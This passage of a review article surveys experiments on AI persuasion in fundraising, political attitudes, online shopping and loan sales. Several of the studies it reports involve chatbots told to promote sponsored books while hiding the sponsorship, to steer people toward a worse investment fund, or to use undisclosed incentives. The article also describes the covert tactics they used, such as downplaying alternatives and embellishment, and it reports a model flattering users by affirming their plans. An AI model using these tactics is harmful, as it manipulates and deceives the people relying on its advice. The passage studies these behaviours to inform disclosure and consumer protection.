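People who thought they were talking to a human also had about twice the odds of giving a different amount than they had promised. Shi and colleagues suggest that people feel pressure to look generous in front of another person. If so, promises made to a bot may better predict what people will give.

### Eighteen canvassers and one language model

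Six years later, language models no longer had Jessie's trouble following a conversation. *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared one with professional fundraisers. They published the paper in June and retitled it *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* when they revised it in November.

The 18 canvassers came from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023, or about £36.50 per donor. They earned £140 an hour, and the best four won prizes of £250 to £1,000. The researchers compared them with Claude Opus 4.6 and instructed the model to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves, one of the strategies from the petition experiments.

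The software randomly assigned 2,888 people to a typed conversation with the model that tried to persuade them (1,528), a canvasser (1,019) or a model that discussed a neutral topic (341). The researchers didn't tell people whether their partner was human. The persuasive conversations typically lasted about ten minutes. Afterwards, everyone could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children.

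Conversations with the AI raised giving by 21.3 pence per person over the control group, compared with 6.6 pence for conversations with canvassers. The AI's lead is well supported, but the estimate that it was about three times as effective is much less precise. In the June version of the paper, the two effects were 17.2 and 6.4 pence, with a 95% confidence interval for the canvassers of 0 to 12.8. If the canvassers' true effect was near the top of that range, the AI was perhaps one and a half times as effective, and if it was near zero, the ratio means very little. This uncertainty comes largely from the small size of the control group.

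The AI raised 14.7 pence more per person than the canvassers did. The share of people who donated was 6 percentage points higher with the AI, and the average gift among donors was 12.9 pence larger. The larger gifts accounted for more of the lead, because six extra donors in every hundred could add at most 6 pence per person, if each gave the full £1.

Comparing gift sizes is slightly less reliable than comparing total giving, because it leaves out everyone who gave nothing. The AI's donors included some people who would have refused a canvasser, and they may have been more or less generous than the rest. But there were probably too few of them to explain most of the difference in gift size. The result is useful because PersuasionForGood could show very little about how much donors give.

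### Was it a fair contest?

The canvassers had experience with this charity, but they had presumably done most of their fundraising in person, and in the experiment they had to type. The software blocked copying and pasting and didn't let them write while they waited for a reply, so they couldn't reuse a prepared pitch. These rules kept AI-written text out of the human conversations, but made the canvassers slower than they might be in an ordinary online chat.

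The task was also very different from a canvasser's usual job. A canvasser who is good at finding someone willing to make a substantial donation may have no special advantage in asking for part of a £1 bonus. The canvassers were paid £140 an hour to motivate them, so a ten-minute conversation cost about £23 in wages and raised 6.6 pence. These figures don't describe the economics of fundraising.

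Afterwards, people rated their partner on 14 statements covering the seven single strategies from the petition experiments. They rated the AI higher on all seven, although its instructions mentioned only the impact of donations. The three biggest gaps were for helping them plan when and how to give (15.0 points), leading them towards a commitment (12.6 points) and giving information about impact (10.3 points).

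One explanation is that the model used several strategies without being told to. Another is that people who liked their partner, or had just decided to give, agreed with any favourable statement about the conversation. The ratings therefore can't show which strategy raised the money. Even when a prompt specifies one strategy, a capable model may do much more than follow it.

### Four and a half months later

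In September 2026, the researchers invited the participants back. Those from the donation experiment received another £1 bonus and decided again how much to give to Save the Children. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on their donations by then, a median of four and a half months after the conversation.

This is weak evidence that the canvassers' effect had disappeared, since it was barely detectable to begin with. It is stronger evidence that the AI's effect had shrunk, because an effect as large as 21.3 pence would be harder to miss. Some lasting benefit is still possible. The researchers hadn't preregistered the follow-up, and people who accept an invitation to return may differ from those who don't.

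The result matters little for a one-off appeal, because the charity keeps the first donation even if its effect on the donor fades. It matters more if the charity hopes to turn a small first gift into regular support.

The team also followed up its experiments on political attitudes, after a median of about five months in one experiment and ten in the others. The effects of both AI and human persuaders had shrunk substantially. Under the elaboration likelihood model, this decline may mean that many people had not thought very hard about what they read. But people also encounter other arguments in that time, and even a carefully formed opinion can change.

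### Thirty-seven claims or twelve

The attitude experiments provide the best evidence about why the AI was more persuasive. Participants rated their agreement with a policy, such as legalising assisted dying or keeping the monarchy, then discussed it with a persuader and rated it again. Hackenburg and colleagues tested several groups of people against language models that had instructions to provide information:

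| Persuader | Preparation | Change in agreement over control (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | None | 4.7 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | Saw the issues a week ahead | 6.9 points |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 points |
| 56 elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 points |
| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | Another 8 hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 points |
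| AI models | None | About 13.9 points |

The debaters included four world champions, and they had chosen the issues they expected to argue best. The coaching tool let them practise with the AI that had beaten them, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and read what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages with more facts, but they improved on their earlier results by only about one point, which was not statistically significant.

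The most obvious difference between the AI and the debaters was speed. Before coaching, the debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words almost instantly. So the researchers also tested a version of the AI that waited about 92 seconds before each reply and wrote about 51 words. This erased its lead over the coached debaters. The estimated difference was zero, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.7 points either way.

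Slowing the AI also cut the number of checkable factual claims from about 37 to about 12 per conversation. Across the groups of people and versions of the AI, the average number of claims strongly predicted persuasion (R² = 0.89). When the AI was slower, people's ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points, while their ratings of how enjoyable the conversation was and how well they felt understood fell by only 6 or 7.

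Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that the AI's advantage probably comes from the amount of information it can deliver. In their experiment, limiting the length and speed of the AI's replies together removed the advantage, but this doesn't isolate the effect of claims, because shorter replies also leave less room for explanations, examples and answers to objections.

The coached debaters' results suggest that the number of claims isn't the whole explanation. Coaching added about 1.6 claims per conversation, a 54% increase, which implies that the debaters went from about three claims to between four and five. The slowed AI made about 12 but was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. Perhaps the debaters chose better facts or used the rest of their words more effectively.

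The claims persuaded people whether or not they were accurate, which is worrying. People may still have thought carefully about the false claims and found them convincing because they couldn't check the figures during the conversation. Or they may have responded to the sheer number of facts.

Some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate. The LSE's article *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* reports that in the earlier experiments on political persuasion, the more information the chatbots gave, the less accurate it tended to be. A developer who rewards a model only for changing minds could therefore end up with one that makes more false claims.

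It is also unclear how far the information result generalises within politics. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) ran two experiments with 19,145 people and seven models, and their results contrast with the earlier finding that prompting models to give information makes them more persuasive. A model may already give plenty of facts without such a prompt, so facts could still matter even if the prompt had little effect.

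### Would more facts raise more money?

The AI may have beaten the canvassers at fundraising for the same reason, since it could write faster and had instructions to provide facts. But the donation experiment didn't include a slowed AI or one with a different strategy, so it can't show whether the facts were responsible.

One reason for doubt is that in the petition experiments, information about the issue changed opinions most but produced the fewest signatures. Facts about a donation's impact may be more useful because they are more closely tied to the decision to give. But a potential donor who is told that a pound can buy something valuable probably needs only a few such facts, and the thirtieth may add very little.

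The AI's advantage on political issues was also largest among people who initially disagreed with the policy. It led the human persuaders by 8.7 points among people whose initial agreement was fairly low and by 3.7 points among those whose agreement was fairly high. Some of this difference may be a ceiling effect. Still, few people object to helping children, so a children's charity, like a campaigner talking to supporters, may gain little from changing opinions.

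### Advice that people liked and didn't follow

The donation-advice experiment mentioned earlier shows that a fluent, informative chatbot doesn't necessarily raise donations. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, entered people in a lottery for £97 and asked them how they would split the prize with the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. The AI adviser was ChatGPT-5.5, the human advisers were other participants, and everyone knew which kind they were supposed to have.

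| Adviser | Average donation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI | £25.80 | £21.90–£29.70 |
| Another participant | £28.30 | £24.50–£32.20 |
| None | £30.40 | £26.20–£34.50 |

None of the differences was significant. People who talked to the AI gave slightly less than those who decided alone, with a 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published statistics, of roughly £10 less to £1 more. An increase of more than about 1% of the prize is therefore unlikely, whereas the AI in the canvasser experiment raised giving by 21% of the bonus.

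Yet people found the AI more convincing than the human advisers and said it had changed their minds slightly more. The AI also wrote an average of 525 words per conversation, about eight times as many as the human advisers, and was more likely to give facts about the charity. This is further evidence that giving people a lot of information isn't enough to raise donations.

The most likely explanation is that nobody had told the AI to raise money. Its prompt described the decision and the lottery, and told it to stay on topic. The model never openly challenged the plans people already had, and it affirmed them in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. The amount people had named before the conversation accounted for about two-thirds of the variation in what they finally gave.

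Maier and colleagues also asked the model directly how it would split the prize, and it gave the whole £97 to charity all 20 times. But when it advised real people, it suggested donating an average of £36.70, almost the same as the £35.90 that human advisers suggested. A developer who tested the model only with the direct question would have greatly overestimated how much it advises people to donate.

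Claude's goal, in contrast, didn't depend on what people initially wanted. An adviser that learns someone plans to give £20 may explain why that amount is reasonable, whereas a persuader can use the same information to ask for £30. The two experiments suggest that this difference matters a great deal, but they also used different models, charities and sums of money, so they don't measure its effect. The sums could matter because a small chance of £97 may feel less real than a £1 bonus already earned. A direct test would use the same model with both prompts and randomly assign participants to one of them.

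People who felt that their adviser, human or AI, agreed with them were also less likely to think it was trying to manipulate them. An adviser that flatters people may therefore avoid reactance, but only by giving up the chance to change their decision. A persuader could try to do both by agreeing with someone's values while asking for more money, much as the commitment strategy did in the petition experiments.

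### Arguing less with an AI

People may also respond differently to the same words if they think an AI wrote them. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people discussed matters of opinion, such as whether morning or evening exercise is better. The researchers told some participants that their partner was an AI and others that it was a person, but a language model wrote all the replies and argued against the participant's view.

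People who thought they were talking to an AI changed their minds more. They also expressed less disagreement, gave fewer reasons for their own view, and used words such as "but" and "however" less often. In pilot studies, people rated AI as harder to persuade, often because they thought its position was fixed or that it couldn't hold an opinion. Tomaino proposes that arguing with AI therefore seems pointless. People who don't argue don't remind themselves why they held their original view, which leaves them easier to persuade.

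Three further results support this explanation. The AI's advantage shrank when the researchers told people that the AI could be persuaded, and when they gave people the goal of persuading their partner. It disappeared when people received a one-way message they couldn't answer. These results make it less likely that people simply trusted the AI more, since greater trust should also have made its one-way message more persuasive.

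The American magazine Reason describes a similar pattern in an earlier debate experiment, where people who believed their opponent was an AI moved further towards its position. But those people were guessing whether their opponent was an AI, so Tomaino's experiments are better evidence that the belief itself makes a difference.

Shi and colleagues found the opposite in 2020. Their participants used words such as "but" and "not" more often when they thought Jessie was a bot. The simplest explanation is again the quality of the program. People who had to correct Jessie would use these words and also realise they were talking to a machine. Tomaino avoided this problem by using a language model for both groups and changing only what people believed about it.

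It isn't clear that openly using an AI would help a charity, even if people argue with it less. *Mitigating the Negative Effect of AI Disclosure on Donation Behavior* (2026) found that people were less willing to donate after learning that AI had designed an appeal, because they suspected manipulation. The effect was much weaker when the charity explained that it used AI to save on overheads. These experiments measured willingness to donate in response to an appeal, not real gifts after a conversation.

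The canvasser experiment doesn't settle the matter, because the researchers didn't tell people who was writing or ask them what they thought. Charities may not always be able to leave out who is writing. Shi and colleagues note that California has required commercial chatbots to identify themselves since July 2019. The advantage Tomaino found may also be smaller in fundraising, because it depends on people having an opinion to defend. Someone deciding whether to give £1 to a children's charity may be reluctant to part with the money, but is unlikely to oppose helping children.

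## Randomised experiments with shopping assistants that promote products

A shopping assistant often has an easier task than a fundraiser, because the customer already wants to buy something and only needs help choosing. Since 2024, several experiments have tested how far a chatbot can steer that choice and whether the customer notices.

### Choosing a free book

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro had 2,012 people in the US choose an e-book that they expected to receive afterwards. All of them read e-books at least one or two days a week. The catalogue contained 5,495 real titles with an average price of $7.40, and the software randomly designated a fifth of the books each person saw as sponsored. The researchers compared five versions of the shop:

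- Search: people typed a query and got pages of ten books, with the two sponsored ones at the top and nothing to identify them as sponsored.
- Placement: a chatbot showed five books at a time, with the sponsored one first. All five had their ordinary catalogue descriptions.
- Persuasion: the chatbot wrote its own descriptions, with instructions to push the sponsored book strongly and never mention the sponsorship.
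- Labelled persuasion: the chatbot again pushed the sponsored book, but participants received a warning that it would promote some products, and those books had a "Sponsored" label.
- Subtle persuasion: the chatbot had instructions to push the sponsored book without anyone noticing, and to keep all the descriptions about the same length.

The researchers recorded whether people chose a sponsored book, whether they then preferred to keep it or exchange it for $1, and whether they could tell which books the shop had favoured. Finally, they revealed the sponsored books and let everyone reconsider the $1 exchange.

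| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score | Kept the book over $1 | Kept it after the reveal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 22.4% | 2.9% | 33.1% | 31.8% |
| Placement | 26.8% | 3.6% | 30.3% | 27.0% |
| Persuasion | 61.2% | 17.9% | 37.6% | 32.4% |
| Labelled persuasion | 55.5% | 35.1% | 38.8% | 33.8% |
| Subtle persuasion | 40.7% | 9.5% | 38.2% | 33.0% |

People choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book 20% of the time. Moving from search to a chatbot did not by itself significantly change how often people picked one, but instructing the chatbot to persuade raised the rate by 34 percentage points over placement alone.

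This is a very large effect, but the choice was easy to change. The chatbot's search tool returned the five books that best matched the request, and the software picked one of them at random to be sponsored, so the sponsored book was on average as good a match as the other four. A reader who had heard of none of them lost little by taking the one the assistant seemed to recommend most enthusiastically. The researchers had also asked participants not to look the books up online, but a real shopper could easily do so.

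Salvi and colleagues say the effect was consistent across the five language models they used. All five did far better than chance when told to persuade, but their rates ranged from 47.6% with GPT-5.2 to 67.9% with Claude Opus 4.5. None of the differences between models was significant, but the study had only about 80 people per model and corrected for 40 comparisons, so some models may still be considerably better at selling than others.

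### Redirecting a choice and creating a sale

A seller can profit from persuasion by switching customers from one product to another, or by selling to people who would otherwise have bought nothing. The choice of book measures only switching, because everyone had to choose one. The offer of $1 comes closer to measuring additional sales, because it let people give the book up.

None of the planned comparisons found a significant difference in how many people kept their book. Suppose people were equally likely to keep sponsored and unsponsored books. Out of 100 people using search, about 33 would keep a book, 7 of them sponsored. Out of 100 people in the persuasion version, about 38 would keep a book, 23 of them sponsored. Sponsored books would gain about 16 readers and other books would lose about 11, leaving a net rise of five that could easily be due to chance.

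Persuasion may also have made people slightly keener on their books. Across the three persuasion versions, 461 of 1,207 people (38%) kept the book, compared with 255 of 805 (32%) in the other two. A gap that size would rarely arise by chance. But the researchers hadn't planned this comparison, and they ran the labelled and subtle versions a few weeks after the other three, so they didn't randomly assign people between the earlier and later versions. After the reveal, the gap shrank to less than four percentage points.

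In every version, more than 60% of people swapped their book for $1, even though it cost several times as much, and almost everyone took the money when the researchers offered $2 in a pilot. This weakens Salvi and colleagues' interpretation of the keep rates as a sign that the models had created genuine conviction, which assumes that people would otherwise have readily swapped their books for cash. One would expect similar keep rates if the five books were about equally appealing and few people cared much which one they got.

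Learning about the promotion lowered the keep rate by about five points in all three persuasion versions and by three in the placement version. In the persuasion version, 26 people switched from the book to the money and five switched the other way, so about one in six of those who had kept their book gave it up. The researchers attribute this to reactance. However, the drop was just as large among people who had seen the labels and should have had less to discover. Perhaps they hadn't taken in what the labels said. The message explaining that the study was about manipulation may also have made people feel they ought to reconsider.

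A shop can also earn more by selling the same customer something more expensive. Zac and Gal (2025), in *The price of advice*, gave 265 people €15 to buy an item of clothing on Amazon and let them keep whatever they didn't spend. Some used ordinary search, some used ChatGPT or Gemini, and some used a version of ChatGPT instructed to steer them towards more expensive products. One of this version's messages suggested that someone looking for a black T-shirt might want something "a little more premium". In an article for the website ProMarket, Zac and Gal report that people who used any of the chatbots spent more than those who used search. The increase was largest with the customised version, at more than €1 on average.

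These shoppers could have kept the money they spent, which makes the result more convincing than one based on a choice between free books. The products they bought had similar Amazon ratings to those bought by the search group, and Zac and Gal conclude that the extra money bought no extra quality. Ratings are a rough guide to quality, because two shirts can have the same rating even if one lasts twice as long. The ordinary chatbots were not told to sell expensive clothes. They seem to have raised spending mainly by recommending well-known brands, whereas Amazon's search favours best sellers. An assistant can therefore cost shoppers money without anyone intending it.

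A study can show that a chatbot creates sales only if customers are free to buy nothing. *Persuasive or Neutral?* (2025) tested this with 282 users of a travel-planning service. Users bought more subscriptions when the chatbot was told to be enthusiastic than when it had no instructions about tone. But a chatbot told to be neutral and expressionless also sold more than the one with no instructions about tone, so enthusiasm can't be the whole explanation. Larger trials in online retail, such as those in *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025), measure real sales but can't separate the effect of persuasion from that of better information.

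### When the promoted product is worse

The sponsored books were about as good as the others, so the book experiment can't show whether a chatbot could persuade people to make a bad choice. *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) tested this with two investment funds, one of which was always worse.

Participants first decided how much of their income to invest in each of six periods, up to 100 units, and then chose a fund. Both funds tracked the same fictional index. The first charged 2 units per purchase and took 9% at the end, while the second charged 6 units and took 3%. Before any growth, someone investing 100 units would keep

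first fund: (100 − 2) × 0.91 = 89.2 units

second fund: (100 − 6) × 0.97 = 91.2 units.

The second fund was therefore better for this person, however the index moved. For anyone investing 66 units or less, the first was better. Without advice, 63.7% of people chose the better fund. The others talked to an adviser that promoted one of the funds, chosen at random:

| Adviser | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted the worse one |
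|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Chatbot from a bank with a stated financial interest | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Another participant, paid by commission | 80.1% | 48.8% |

Changing which fund the chatbot promoted shifted the share of people who chose the better fund by about 53 percentage points, compared with 31 points for the human advisers. In a smaller group, professional financial advisers came closer to the chatbot's effect but didn't match it. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025) also found that chatbots with hidden incentives led people to worse decisions. In its financial scenarios, 31.7% of people switched to the best option after talking to a neutral chatbot, compared with 5.3% after talking to a manipulative one.

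The fund experiment is good evidence that people will follow a chatbot against their own interests when they can't easily check its advice. But given the stated odds for the index, choosing the wrong fund cost a person who invested everything only about 6 pence on average. Someone choosing a pension might do the sums more carefully or ask a second adviser, although real fees can also be hard to compare.

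### Who noticed the promotion

To measure detection, Salvi and colleagues asked participants whether they had noticed any bias in the recommendations. Those who said yes then picked out the books they thought the shop had favoured. Their score was the percentage of those picks that were sponsored, so someone who named one sponsored book and one ordinary book scored 50%. Participants who said they had noticed no bias scored zero.

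The average score therefore combines the share of people who reported bias with how accurately they identified it. In the persuasion version, only 22.3% reported bias, but those who did were right about 80.1% of their picks. Multiplying these figures gives the overall score of 17.9%. In the subtle version, 14.6% reported bias and were right about 68.0% of their picks. Most people who scored zero had reported no bias.

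It is less clear that participants were unaware of the promotion. In the version with a warning and labelled books, 60% still reported no bias. Some may have overlooked the labels, while others may have seen them but not considered labelled advertising a form of bias. The survey didn't ask whether people remembered the labels. Participants could also have noticed that the assistant strongly recommended one book and assumed it was a good match.

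Noticing the promotion also offers only limited protection. In *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and colleagues, 2024), people made a hypothetical choice between two products after talking to an assistant that favoured one of them. About 36% would have chosen differently if the assistant had favoured the other. The steering still had a significant effect on the 61% who noticed it, though a smaller one than on the rest. The higher detection rate is unsurprising, because a preference is easier to spot with two products than with a whole catalogue.

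When the assistant was instructed to hide the promotion instead of being openly enthusiastic, the share of participants choosing a sponsored book fell by a third, while the share reporting bias fell by only about eight percentage points. A shop that cared only about selling sponsored products would do better to have the assistant promote them openly, unless getting caught would drive away many customers.

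### How the models sold the books

The researchers developed a list of 11 strategies by reading samples of the conversations. Six make a book sound better and five make it sound worse. Three language models then labelled all 1,207 conversations from the persuasion versions, and a label counted only if all three agreed. The team compared how often the models used each strategy for sponsored books and for the others. These are the six most common in the ordinary persuasion version, with the association between each strategy and choice across all three versions:

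| Strategy | Difference in use | Association with choosing a sponsored book |
|---|---|---|
| Positive amplification, such as calling a book a must-read | 96 points more for sponsored books | Not significant |
| Personalisation, linking the book to the reader's stated tastes | 65 points more for sponsored books | +11.8 points |
| Embellishment, such as praise from critics that the catalogue doesn't mention | 43 points more for sponsored books | Not significant |
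| Social proof, citing a book's popularity as a reason to read it | 33 points more for sponsored books | Not significant |
| Active hedging, adding caveats and warnings | 55 points more for other books | +20.9 points |
| Understated description, giving a flat summary with no reason to read the book | 42 points more for other books | +18.9 points |

The associations compare a conversation that treated all the books alike with one that used the strategy as unequally as possible. For hedging, the most unequal conversation has caveats about every unsponsored book and none about the sponsored one. The assistants rarely made outright false claims in favour of sponsored books, and the rate was only about 3 points higher than for the others.

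Salvi and colleagues conclude that the models persuaded people more by playing down the alternatives than by praising the sponsored book. Playing down the competition is not one of Cialdini's six principles. An assistant can steer a reader this way without saying anything false, for example by describing one novel warmly and dismissing another as "a collection of cosmic horror short stories".

But the evidence for this ranking is weak. The models gave nearly every sponsored book glowing praise, so there were hardly any conversations without praise for comparison. The confidence intervals for hedging and personalisation also overlap considerably. When the researchers added features such as description length to the analysis, none of the strategies remained significant after correction.

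The models also chose their strategies during the conversation, which creates the same problem as with the recorded fundraisers. Suppose a reader asks for a cheerful mystery and the sponsored book happens to be the only cheerful one of the five. An honest assistant would warn the reader about the other four, but the reader would probably have chosen the sponsored book anyway, so the warning could look persuasive even if it had no effect.

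Personalisation has the same problem, because an assistant can most easily link a book to someone's tastes when the book actually suits them. This kind of personalisation may still be more useful to a seller than sorting customers into shopper types, because the assistant only has to use what the person has just asked for.

### What labels can and cannot do

With the warning and labels, 55.5% of people chose a sponsored book, compared with 61.2% without them. The difference was not statistically significant, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 13 points fewer to 1 point more, so the warning and labels may have kept a fair number of people from choosing sponsored books.

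The results also differed between models, which is another reason for caution. With GPT-5.2, people chose sponsored books more often in the labelled version (60.0%, compared with 47.6% without labels). With the other four models combined, they chose them less often (about 54%, compared with 65%). This difference may be chance, but the labelled version also changed the chatbot's instructions, because the chatbot no longer had to hide the sponsorship. GPT-5.2 might have promoted the books more freely as a result, which would mask some of the labels' benefit. A cleaner test would show people the same messages with and without labels. *LLMAdBench* (2026) comes close by keeping the question, answer and advertisement the same and varying only the advertisement's position and label, but it measures which version people prefer rather than what they buy.

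Even so, more than half the people who were given the warning and labels chose a sponsored book. A label on a search result covers the whole advertisement, so a shopper can skip it and read the rest. In a conversation, the assistant also promotes the sponsored book by describing the others with less enthusiasm, and those descriptions have no label. A reader who sees "Sponsored" beside one book may discount the praise for it without realising that the assistant has undersold the other four.

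The disclosure in the fund experiment left out even more. Greubel and colleagues told people that the bank would receive a bonus depending on their choice, but not which fund would earn it, so a suspicious investor could not tell whether to choose the recommended fund or avoid it. The disclosure made no significant difference, but the researchers ran the two chatbot versions on different days instead of randomly assigning people to them.

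More specific disclosure reduced persuasion in a political experiment. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 UK adults discuss a policy with a chatbot that argued for one side. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without any disclosure, and by 13.1 points with a prominent label saying that the content was AI-generated. When people also saw the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its aim, support rose by 6.3 points.

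The AI label probably failed because at least 98% of people in every group, including those who saw no label, knew that they had talked to a chatbot. Since August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required companies to inform people when they are talking to an AI system. The rule may have other benefits, but this experiment suggests that it will do little to weaken persuasion by an obvious chatbot.

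A shop could similarly tell customers that its assistant has instructions to make sponsored books sound better than the rest, but none of these experiments tested that on shoppers. People discussing a policy can use what they already believe to argue back, and those who saw the instructions reported doing so more. The warning might work less well for someone choosing between five unfamiliar novels, because they have much less prior knowledge to argue from.

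A general warning may not be enough either. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested banners on 2,610 people who talked to a chatbot designed to approve of whatever they had done. One banner warned that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. The warnings changed how people saw the chatbot but not how much it influenced them. Quoting the chatbot's instructions may work better because it shows people what the chatbot is about to do in their own conversation.

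Shoppers can also ask for information in a form that is harder to slant. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) builds on an earlier finding that most of 23 language models recommended a sponsored flight costing about twice as much as the alternative when their operator gently nudged them. A short request for a table defeated the sponsored recommendations in 12 models. A table with the same facts about every product would leave less room for hedging about some and overpraising others. But the study tested what the models recommended, not what people bought, and shoppers who don't suspect a slant have little reason to ask for a table.

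## Field experiments with real customers and donors

In a field experiment, researchers randomly vary what people come across in ordinary life. Customers spend their own money, often without knowing about the experiment, and can leave or hang up at any time. By contrast, the shoppers who chose free e-books or spent €15 on clothes knew they were in a study, and the researchers supplied the book or the money.

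### A bot selling loans by phone

Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019), in *Machines vs. Humans*, randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to receive a call selling loans from either a voice bot or a human. When customers weren't told the caller was a bot, it was as effective as proficient human sellers and about four times as effective as inexperienced ones. When they were told before the conversation, purchases fell by about 80%.

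If the inexperienced sellers had sold a loan to 5% of the people they called, the bot would have sold one to about 20% when it didn't disclose that it was a bot, and to about 4% when it did. The 20% is less remarkable than it sounds, because the calls were highly structured and probably gave good human sellers little chance to use their skill.

Luo and colleagues attribute the fall to a prejudice against machines. Customers thought the bot that identified itself was less knowledgeable and less empathetic, although it was just as competent. The fall was smaller when the bot identified itself later, and among customers with more experience of AI. Late disclosure benefits the seller, but customers learn about the bot when the information is least useful to them.

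The labels in the book experiment, by contrast, reduced how often people chose sponsored books by only about six points. One reason for the difference may be that people in 2019 had little experience of capable machines. Another may be that the book choosers had to finish the task, whereas someone who gets an unwanted call from a bot can hang up. If so, the announcement mainly made people hang up, and the bot might have persuaded those who stayed on the line almost as well as it would have without it.

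### Five AI tools in an online shop

*Generative AI and Sales Productivity* describes seven randomised trials that a large international shopping platform ran between September 2023 and June 2024. Each trial added generative AI to one part of the business, and five of them tracked sales:

| AI tool | What the control group got | Sample | Change in sales | Change in share who bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
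| Chatbot for questions before a purchase | A notice that no customer service was available | 44,614 customers | +16.3% | +21.7% |
| Search that interprets what a query means | Basic translation of the query | 1.8 million customers | +2.9% | +1.2% |
| Product descriptions | Human-written descriptions, or none | 4.8 million customers | +2.1% | +1.3% |
| Messages sent to customers' phones | Mostly standard messages written by staff | 13.7 million customers | +1.6% (not significant) | +3.0% |
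| Titles for Google advertisements | Sellers' own titles | 1.2 million products | −4.5% (not significant) | −2.3% (not significant) |

These are relative changes. Among customers who asked a question before buying, about 6.0% made a purchase without the chatbot and 7.3% with it, or one extra buyer for roughly every 76 people who asked. The estimate of a 16.3% rise in sales is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 5% to 28%.

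The tools increased the number of buyers but didn't significantly increase how much each buyer spent. Unlike Zac and Gal's clothes shoppers, the platform's customers were free to buy nothing, so the extra buyers are evidence that AI can create a sale. However, some of them might have bought the same product from another shop if the chatbot hadn't answered.

One of the paper's five authors worked for the platform and two others consulted for it. That is a reason for some caution, though they also published the two results that didn't show a significant rise in sales.

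### Persuading customers or answering their questions

The chatbot's large effect depends partly on the comparison group. Customers in the control group asked a question and got an automatic notice that nobody could help, which may have put some of them off buying. The chatbot alone provided service comparable to human staff. When human staff took over the harder questions from the chatbot, sales were 25% higher than with no service and 11.5% higher than with human staff alone. The researchers treat the 11.5% as a conservative estimate of what AI adds, but it was not statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

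These comparisons suggest that much of the chatbot's benefit came from simply answering customers' questions. Someone who wants to know whether a charger fits a British socket may buy it once they learn that it does, without any persuasion.

The other tools mostly fit this explanation. The improved search changed which products people saw, not how they were described, so persuasive wording can't explain its 2.9% gain. The phone messages and advertisement titles come closest to pure advertising, and neither raised sales significantly. However, only about 40% of people assigned to AI-written messages received them, and slightly more people in that group made a purchase. The advertisement titles got fewer views, perhaps because Google's system ranked them lower, so the trial doesn't show how people would have responded if they had seen the titles equally often.

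Returns fell by 3.9% with the new descriptions and by 11.4% with the phone messages, and they did not rise significantly with the chatbot or the search tool. This suggests that the tools did not lead customers to make purchases they regretted, although some unhappy customers keep a cheap product because returning it is too much trouble.

The gains were larger among newer and less active customers, who may have had more to learn about the products or may have been easier to persuade. The researchers say they can't separate the two explanations, and they couldn't check which strategies the chatbot used because the platform didn't give them its conversations. A trial could help separate the explanations by giving some customers a chatbot that only answers questions and others one that also recommends buying.

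### What raises donations

The evidence on donations covers many more techniques but is harder to interpret. *What Works to Increase Charitable Donations?* (Saeri, Slattery and colleagues, 2022) combined 21 systematic reviews, which together included 1,339 studies and more than two million participants. The average effect of a technique on whether people gave, or how much, was a correlation of 0.08 (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.12).

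A correlation of 0.08 means that donation rates with and without the technique differ by about 8 percentage points if half of the people in a trial donate, or about 5 points if only one in ten does. Either difference would be valuable to a charity that can use the technique for free.

*Most efficient message framing to promote charitable giving*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists four approaches as having the best support: presenting the gift as a benefit to an individual, exposing people to others' generosity, explaining what the donation achieves, and making gifts tax-deductible or telling people that they are. Exposing people to others' generosity resembles Cialdini's consensus and the self-modelling in PersuasionForGood, and explaining what a gift achieves is close to the impact information in the petition experiment. Making gifts tax-deductible lowers the cost of giving,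 so, like the extra mark for self-assessment, it isn't really a persuasion strategy.

The evidence for these findings is weaker than the number of studies suggests. In *Research summary: what works to promote charitable donations*, Saeri and colleagues report that none of the 21 reviews followed best practice. They ask for more randomised field trials that measure real behaviour, and for laboratory experiments with meaningful sums of money. They are also unsure that the average of 0.08 reflects the true effect, so it is not a reliable guide to what a charity would find in its own appeals.

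Getting more donors doesn't necessarily mean raising more money. Charities sometimes tell people that even a tiny gift helps, which O'Keefe and Hoeken's review found to be one of the more reliable ways to get people to comply. But a reply under the post *What works to promote charitable donations?* cites a review of ten research reports that found similar total donations with and without this line. Most likely, the line brings in more donors but lowers the average gift by making small gifts seem acceptable. A charity might still want the extra donors if it can persuade them to give again.

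### The argument over missing effects

In the autumn of 2026, several writers asked why they couldn't find large effects outside experiments if chatbots can raise more money than professional canvassers.

Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, accepts that AI can change minds but thinks that getting someone's attention and shifting a view they already hold are harder than making a persuasive argument. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, goes further and argues that persuasion in studies hasn't carried over to the real world. People in studies have agreed to take part, pay attention to long messages and generally trust the source, whereas a doorstep canvasser first has to keep the resident from closing the door.

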